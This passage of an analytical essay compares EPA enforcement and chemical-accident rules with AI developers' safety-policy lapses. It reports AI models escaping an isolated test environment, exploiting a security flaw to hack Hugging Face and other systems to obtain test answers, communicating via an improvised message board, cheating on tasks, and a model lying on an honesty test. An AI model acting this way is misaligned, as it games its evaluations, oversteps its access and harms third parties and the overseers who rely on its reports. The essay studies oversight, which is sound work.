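Without escalation, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher for the same total fines, or fines would have to be 519 percent higher to keep pollution at the same level. Doubling the fines for high priority violators would reduce damage by only about 3 percent, so the existing system already gets most of the benefit. If fines rose only as fast as the damage from pollution, they would have to be about five times as high as existing fines to keep total pollution at its actual level.

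To get the 164 percent figure, the researchers held total fines constant while the number of violators grew almost sevenfold, so the average fine per violator fell from about $6,500 a quarter to under $1,000. Much of the extra pollution therefore comes from fines becoming too small to deter violations. The 519 percent figure avoids this problem but is imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval for the average fine of $1,465 to $6,750.

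Because EPA collects the emissions data only every three years, Blundell and colleagues also assumed that each plant pollutes the average amount for its status. Power plants and other utilities averaged about $97 million of pollution damage a quarter in high priority status and $15 million in compliance. If dirtier plants are more likely to get that status, a clean plant that entered it would pollute much less than the model assumes. The model also counts only large investments and leaves out cheaper improvements in how plants operate.

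Still, this is the best available estimate of the effect of threatening repeat violators with higher fines. The result does not depend on past violations predicting new ones, because the model assumes that a plant's type does not affect whether it first falls out of compliance. Escalation works in the model because it gives violators a reason to fix their problems, and those that can do so cheaply act before the fines get high. The study measured routine pollution, so it can't show whether escalation prevents explosions or deaths.

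EPA has also narrowed the policy since then. *Timely and Appropriate Enforcement Response to High Priority Violations* (Brooks, 2014) replaced a complicated matrix with six categories, according to Dykema's *Clean Air Act Revision Makes Two Major Changes to Policy* (2014). EPA also dropped a public watch list of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems. The Environmental Integrity Project and more than 80 other groups objected that a violation now had to last at least seven days to count as high priority, although refineries can release large amounts of toxic gas in much less time. The seven-day test applies only to certain emission limits, but the objection is a good one for those limits. The 2014 policy was still on EPA's list of current policies after October 2025.

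### Extra duties after a chemical accident

EPA's rules for preventing chemical accidents use a facility's past accidents rather than its past violations. Under a 2024 rule, one reportable accident triggers extra duties for most facilities in the Risk Management Program. The facility must investigate the root cause and hire an independent auditor to check its compliance, where it could previously audit itself. An oil refinery or chemical manufacturer that has had an accident since its last hazard analysis must also study whether safer technology is practicable and adopt at least one practicable safeguard, or an equivalent combination of measures.

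These duties may never take effect. EPA adopted a similar audit requirement in 2017, repealed it in 2019 and brought it back in 2024. In March 2025 EPA announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed in February 2026, would undo much of that rule. Existing facilities would no longer have to study or adopt safer technology. EPA would either abolish the audit requirement, or limit it to facilities with two accidents in five years and end it after ten years.

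*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (Spencer Fane, August 2026) reported that the comment period had closed and a final rule was expected later that year. Until EPA issues one, the 2024 rule remains law, and facilities have until May 10, 2027, to comply with most of its new requirements.

EPA says it lacks the data to predict which facilities will have a second accident. It points out that of 801 facilities with an accident in 2004–2013, 522 (65 percent) did not have another within ten years. It therefore doubts that every facility with one accident needs an outside auditor.

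But the other 35 percent did have another accident, which is a high rate for this program. From 2014 through 2023, 757 facilities had at least one accident, or about 6 percent of the roughly 12,000 registered at any one time. A facility that has had one accident is therefore five to six times as likely as the average facility to have an accident over a decade. Based on EPA's numbers, past accidents seem to be a much stronger warning sign than minor violations have been in any study of deaths or chemical releases.

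Some of that difference must come from the type of facility. A large refinery has more equipment that can fail than a small cold-storage warehouse, however well both are run. An honest facility may also report accidents that another would conceal. These accidents are not minor lapses, since a facility has to report a release only if it did real harm or forced people to evacuate or shelter.

Even if past accidents predict future ones, audits may not prevent them. EPA says that audits in its legal settlements have had clear benefits, but it can't tell from those few cases how well audits would work elsewhere. It also worries that a poor audit could divert staff from real hazards. The evidence for requiring safer technology is also weak. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates were no lower in places that already had similar requirements, and New Jersey, which has such a program, had too few accidents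 for EPA to draw conclusions.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, "Common Sense" is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* opposes weakening the audits and argues that "one disaster is too many". EPA estimates that abolishing the audits would save about $7.5 million a year, out of about $240 million for the whole proposal, so cost is not a strong reason to drop them.

If EPA keeps audits for facilities with two accidents, it plans to use the ten years to test whether the audits work, partly by comparing accidents before and after each one. That comparison would make audits look effective even if they did nothing, because facilities chosen just after two accidents will usually have fewer in the next few years. The group would also be small, since only 57 facilities had more than one accident from 2019 through 2023. EPA would learn more by requiring audits at a random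 half of the facilities that have had one accident and comparing them with the other half.

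## What this evidence implies for reading AI developers' minor lapses

The companies that build the most powerful AI models sometimes break their safety rules in small ways. Many people fear that one of these companies will lose control of a model, or release one that helps someone kill thousands, and want to know whether the small lapses are a warning sign. Nobody can test this the way researchers have tested it at mines, but the studies of mines, plants and building sites suggest which lapses deserve attention.

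Most of the rules are the companies' own. Since September 2023, developers have published policies that describe which dangers they will test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a policy of this kind and follow it, so they can now violate the law by violating their own policies.

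### Four kinds of lapse

AI developers sometimes publish safety documents late or not at all. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy that California's SB 53 requires. It commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for its next three major releases, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

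OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its risk management, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed these models under the older framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

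Google may have broken a safety commitment for a week in February 2026. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a survey based on the Midas Project's tracking. On February 12, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever a model improved materially, but it published none with this release. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done additional evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but Google has not confirmed this.

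Skipping a safeguard is potentially worse than publishing a document late. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating calls for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

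The case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was clearer. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, xAI published a policy against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. Drew also concluded, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, that the release violated the policy. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

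Developers can also change a rule before it requires a real sacrifice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if a model reached certain danger thresholds before the matching safeguards were ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had also published a second, less detailed framework for legal purposes, so its more detailed policy remained voluntary. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead."

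The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine developers, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those views could affect the grades, but the changes to the pledges are on record.

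The last kind of lapse is an incident in a developer's own operations. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged its models' role the following week.

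The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a summary of the technical report OpenAI published in August, describes earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the internet from the test environment. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which OpenAI traced to agents (models that act on their own) using an improvised message board, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI also found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The agents also got into other companies' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

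OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, namely models in everyday internal use and the largest training runs. Other runs in which a model could use tools had no such monitoring.

### How these lapses compare with plant records

Missing documents and skipped steps resemble citations because each concerns a specific written rule. But inspectors issue citations, whereas most of these lapses are a watchdog's allegations, which the developer disputes. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. For now, the allegations are more like the complaints that prompt OSHA inspections, which may be right but have not yet been checked on site.

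The incidents resemble near misses. The July breach harmed Hugging Face, but the harm was far below what SB 53 treats as catastrophic, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The escapes in May were near misses for the July breach.

Loosened commitments have no good equivalent in a plant's record, since a factory can't rewrite OSHA's rules. People also have to guess what a missing document implies about a developer's future conduct, whereas a developer that withdraws a pledge to pause has said openly what it might do in the situation they fear.

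Counting a withdrawn pledge against a developer can make it look worse for being honest. A developer that privately expects to break its pledge but leaves it on its website has a cleaner record than one that withdraws it. If Karnofsky is right, withdrawing the pledge could even improve the risk assessments, because the staff who write them would no longer expect an unwelcome result to stop the company's work. The public would still lose a promise it could have held the company to.

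### Warnings or paperwork

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thinks small lapses matter because the rules are so easy to follow. SB 53 mostly requires a company to choose its own safety plan and be honest about it. He therefore called the alleged GPT-5.3-Codex violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, rejected OpenAI's defense and said of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." One person quoted in Fortune said the July breach "should be a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously".

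The argument that the lapses are trivial comes mostly from the developers, who seldom call them lapses. If OpenAI is right about its two frameworks, the missing risk tiers are labels for work it had already done. Some of that work exists. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests of whether Astra would overstep its authority, which is a large part of what a loss-of-control tier should summarize. A reader could therefore think that OpenAI broke its rule without believing that it had ignored the danger.

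The evidence from industrial plants is mixed. Violation histories did not predict incidents at Dutch chemical companies, and Ira Helsloot thought many of the violations were mere paperwork. But OSHA penalties were higher at sites that had often broken EPA's rules, so neglect in one area seems to go with neglect in another.

Johnston's argument also has a gap, because following an easy rule is good evidence that a company pays attention but weak evidence that it would give up a lot of money. A company might skip a form it considers pointless and still stop a dangerous training run, or file every form on time and continue the run.

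### Questions to ask about a lapse

A minor lapse is a better warning when it concerns the same hazard as the feared failure. A gas leak, for example, is a better warning of an explosion than a missing guardrail is. If the fear is that a model escapes human control, a missing loss-of-control assessment is more relevant than a missing manipulation assessment. The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation is more relevant still, because it concerns safeguards against a model that acts on its own.

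Johnston made this connection after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had said in February that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The models that hacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days. "So where are the safeguards now", he asked (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*).

The February lapse may not have led to the July breach. The models were different, and the breach happened in a test environment. OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards it used for released products at the time would have stopped the hack. If so, the problem was that OpenAI had not extended those safeguards to the test environment. The June alert is hard to reconcile with this explanation, since OpenAI's monitoring did detect something and the evaluation continued anyway. As with Upper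 Big Branch, people looked for an earlier lapse because they already knew about the disaster. A proper comparison would include developers that skipped similar safeguards and had no breach.

We might not know if other developers had done the same. Citations depend on inspection effort, and the lapses we know about at AI companies depend on how much each company publishes. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that its measures might not appear to meet the framework. The Midas Project could quote that admission because OpenAI had published it.

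The Future of Life Institute told four of the nine companies it assessed (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish a full safety framework. A watchdog can't catch a company breaking a framework it has never published. Yet the institute's panel gave DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades and the other two a D−, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which account for many of the lapses described here, had the two highest scores. A simple count of lapses would therefore be misleading, although the grades don't prove that the less transparent companies are more dangerous, because they are partly based on transparency.

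Clear rules, like candor, make a developer's violations easier to identify. Anyone could compare 71.9 percent with xAI's limit of 50 percent. If xAI had promised to deploy only models that were "sufficiently honest", nobody could have shown that it broke its word. A ranking by known violations therefore favors developers with vague promises.

Counting lapses also favors developers that release fewer models. A company that releases ten models a year has more chances to miss a document than one that releases two. Lapses per release would be a fairer measure, though still a crude one.

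A first lapse may be an oversight, but a company that repeats it after a complaint has either decided that the rule doesn't matter or can't get its staff to follow it. By this standard, the worst known case is the lead-up to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's own staff saw models reach the internet in May, and the models could still do so in July.

The public allegations are harder to judge. OpenAI left out the risk tiers three times, but this may have been one decision that affected three releases. Its conduct since September, when the complaint became public, is a better test. The February allegation concerned a different rule, so the later one does not repeat it. The two may still reflect how the company is managed, as oil on a plant's floor one year and an unguarded press the next might.

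A lapse that a developer has corrected is weaker evidence of future trouble, just as a citation is once a plant has made the repair. After the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned run until August 28 and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

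OpenAI then built a test based on the breach, in which a model facing very hard tasks could cheat by attacking the systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the test already knowing what had gone wrong. Employers who fixed only the machine the inspector had seen would also have passed a second inspection of it. A better sign would be fewer incidents of kinds OpenAI had not thought to test for.

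After Grok Code Fast 1, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just under the company's limit. (Gallagher calls the score an honesty rate, but it makes sense only as a rate of lying.) The model may have been more honest, or xAI may have worked on the score until it passed, as a mine operator can aim to stay just below MSHA's thresholds.

### Where the comparison with plants fails

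The first difference is the number of cases. The mine studies covered tens of thousands of mines, while even 53 chemical plants with serious accidents were too few to rule out a link with injury rates. METR counted twelve AI developers with safety policies. Even if each had a hypothetical 5 percent chance of a serious event every year, the twelve together would have about three events in five years, too few for any statistical method to reveal much. There is also no set of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a base rate.

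AI developers also change faster than mines do. A developer's record from 2024 describes a company with weaker models, fewer agents and possibly different managers. It was safer to assume in the mine studies that a mine would be much the same the following year.

No one regularly inspects AI companies. An AI developer with no known lapses may have kept its problems to itself, whereas a mine with few citations has at least passed its regular inspections. The May and June warnings at OpenAI became public only when OpenAI published its report in late August, the same day two independent research firms published theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Those warnings were far better than any missing document, but no outsider could have used them to predict the breach.

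AI developers' violations are also hard to compare because each developer writes its own rules. Two factories that OSHA cites for the same violation have broken the same rule, but when two AI developers break their own frameworks, one may have missed an ambitious commitment and the other a trivial one. A developer can also reduce its future violations without becoming any safer, by weakening the rule. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models were then approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. A company has most reason to loosen its rules at that point, but it also learns then what the old rules left out, and OpenAI says it wants broader safeguards. Finding out which happened will require comparing the two versions.

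The most important difference is that a serious failure at an AI company may be a deliberate decision. Esso postponed a hazard study at Longford to save money, but nobody there intended an explosion. The leaders of an AI company might knowingly release a model that their own staff consider too dangerous, because a competitor is about to release something similar. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to take that power away from the leadership.

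Studies of industrial plants test whether sloppy management leads to accidents, so they provide very little evidence about deliberate decisions to take enormous risks. A company can be careful about everything else and still make such a decision. A missed deadline is weak evidence of what an AI developer's leaders will do when stopping would mean losing their lead, and how they acted the last time a safety rule required a large sacrifice is better evidence.

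There is one good example so far. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused only the Astra work that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. Whether this kept the promise depends on how one reads it. The promise requires a halt only until the safeguards are specified, so a company that specified them early enough would never have to halt. OpenAI was specifying them as it made the announcement.

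OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that this surprised people because Anthropic has a reputation for being more cautious. Anthropic said that its commitment to safety had not changed. Anyone judging OpenAI by the February allegations against it would probably not have expected it to slow down first. But OpenAI had just had a very public breach, and delaying a model by a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning it. The episode shows that OpenAI will give up something for safety, but it doesn't show how much it would give up.

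### How far to change one's mind

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer is unreliable, meaning that it would cut corners on a dangerous model. If the developer then misses a safety document, how much this should change that estimate depends on how much more often unreliable developers miss documents than reliable ones do. The numbers here are invented to show the method.

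If 60 percent of unreliable developers and 40 percent of reliable ones would have such a lapse, the lapse is 1.5 times as likely from an unreliable developer. If 20 out of 100 developers are unreliable, 12 of those 20 would have the lapse, and so would 32 of the 80 reliable ones. A developer with the lapse would therefore have a 12 in 44 chance, or 27 percent, of being unreliable.

| Chance of a known lapse if unreliable | Chance of a known lapse if reliable | Ratio | Chance that a developer with the lapse is unreliable |
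|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 66% | 60% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 20% |
| 24% | 32% | 0.75 | 16% |

With a ratio of 1.1, the estimate rises only to about 22 percent, which would rarely justify a different decision. In the third row, almost every developer has the lapse, so it doesn't distinguish one from another. Agent misbehavior may be a lapse of this kind. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. Such incidents are a poor reason to trust one company over another, though they may still show an industry-wide problem.

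The last row keeps the 60 and 40 percent from the first row but assumes that the public learns about only 40 percent of lapses at unreliable developers and 80 percent at reliable ones. A known lapse then makes it slightly less likely that the developer is unreliable, because unreliable developers hide more of their lapses. Nobody knows whether the real figures are like this. But even a modest difference in candor can make a known lapse a sign of reliability, and AI companies appear to differ more than modestly.

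Three independent lapses, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise an estimate of 20 percent to about 46 percent. But if one decision caused all three, as may be true of OpenAI's missing risk tiers, they count as one lapse and the estimate rises only to 27 percent.

A real breach should be given a higher ratio than a missing document. At chemical facilities, too, past accidents were a much stronger warning sign than minor violations. Some of that difference came from the type of facility. Similarly, only a developer with very capable models can have one that hacks another company, so a developer with such a breach should be compared with others whose models are equally capable.

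### What audits and new laws will add to the record

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed an AI accord with the White House in September, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They will also form internal teams to monitor model safety by that date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, and announce how they will introduce controls so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is the hazard in the Hugging Face breach. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have a committee of independent board members review compliance by the same day.

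Unlike the companies' own frameworks, these promises and their deadlines are the same for all six companies, so a missed deadline will be easy to compare. But hiring an auditor is easy, so all six may well do it, and then the record will not distinguish them. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no date by which they must finish. The auditors' findings could be far more useful than knowing that a company hired an auditor, if the companies let outsiders see them.

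An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Gallagher thinks an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its legal framework would probably find that it had, because Anthropic wrote the framework to be easy to satisfy. She suggests using corporate accounting as a model, in which an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball, however, has argued that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to write good standards, and that SB 53's flexibility is a strength. That flexibility does make developers harder to compare, because each company's violations are of its own framework.

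The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes yearly reports on critical safety incidents by the state's Office of Emergency Services, starting on January 1, 2027. The reports will aggregate the incidents and omit company names. They could therefore help to estimate the base rate of such incidents, which is missing now, but they won't show which developer has more of them. If MSHA had published only the national total of roof falls, researchers could have tracked the trend, but they couldn't have done the studies that linked near misses to deaths at particular mines.

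The law's supporters see gathering evidence as its main purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way for governments to learn about AI risks before they decide on stricter rules, and says it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. If the state brings a case, its findings would be the first real equivalent of a regulator's citation.

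OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request might be partly sincere, but that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors and help its image after the breach. A developer gives up little by publicly supporting a law, so that support is weaker evidence about the developer than an expensive delay is.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI reported to the European AI Office. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the law required a report in this case but might not in future ones. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. If Küsters is right, the rules leave out some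 of the most useful near misses. The May escapes, the June alert and the breach all happened during testing, when a developer still has time to fix a model before anyone else uses it.

METR wants AI companies to log every incident in which an agent clearly violates its developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the causes of the most serious ones. This would come closest to what MSHA requires of mines. To compare developers, outsiders would need the companies' names, a common definition of an incident, and some measure of how much work the agents did, such as the hours they ran. A company that ran ten times as many agents as its rivals could have ten times as many incidents without being more careless. Companies would also have to report incidents whether or not they were embarrassing. AI developers may have become more forthcoming after July 2026, just as mines may report near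 misses more readily after a death, so a rise in reported incidents since then would not by itself mean that their models had become more dangerous.
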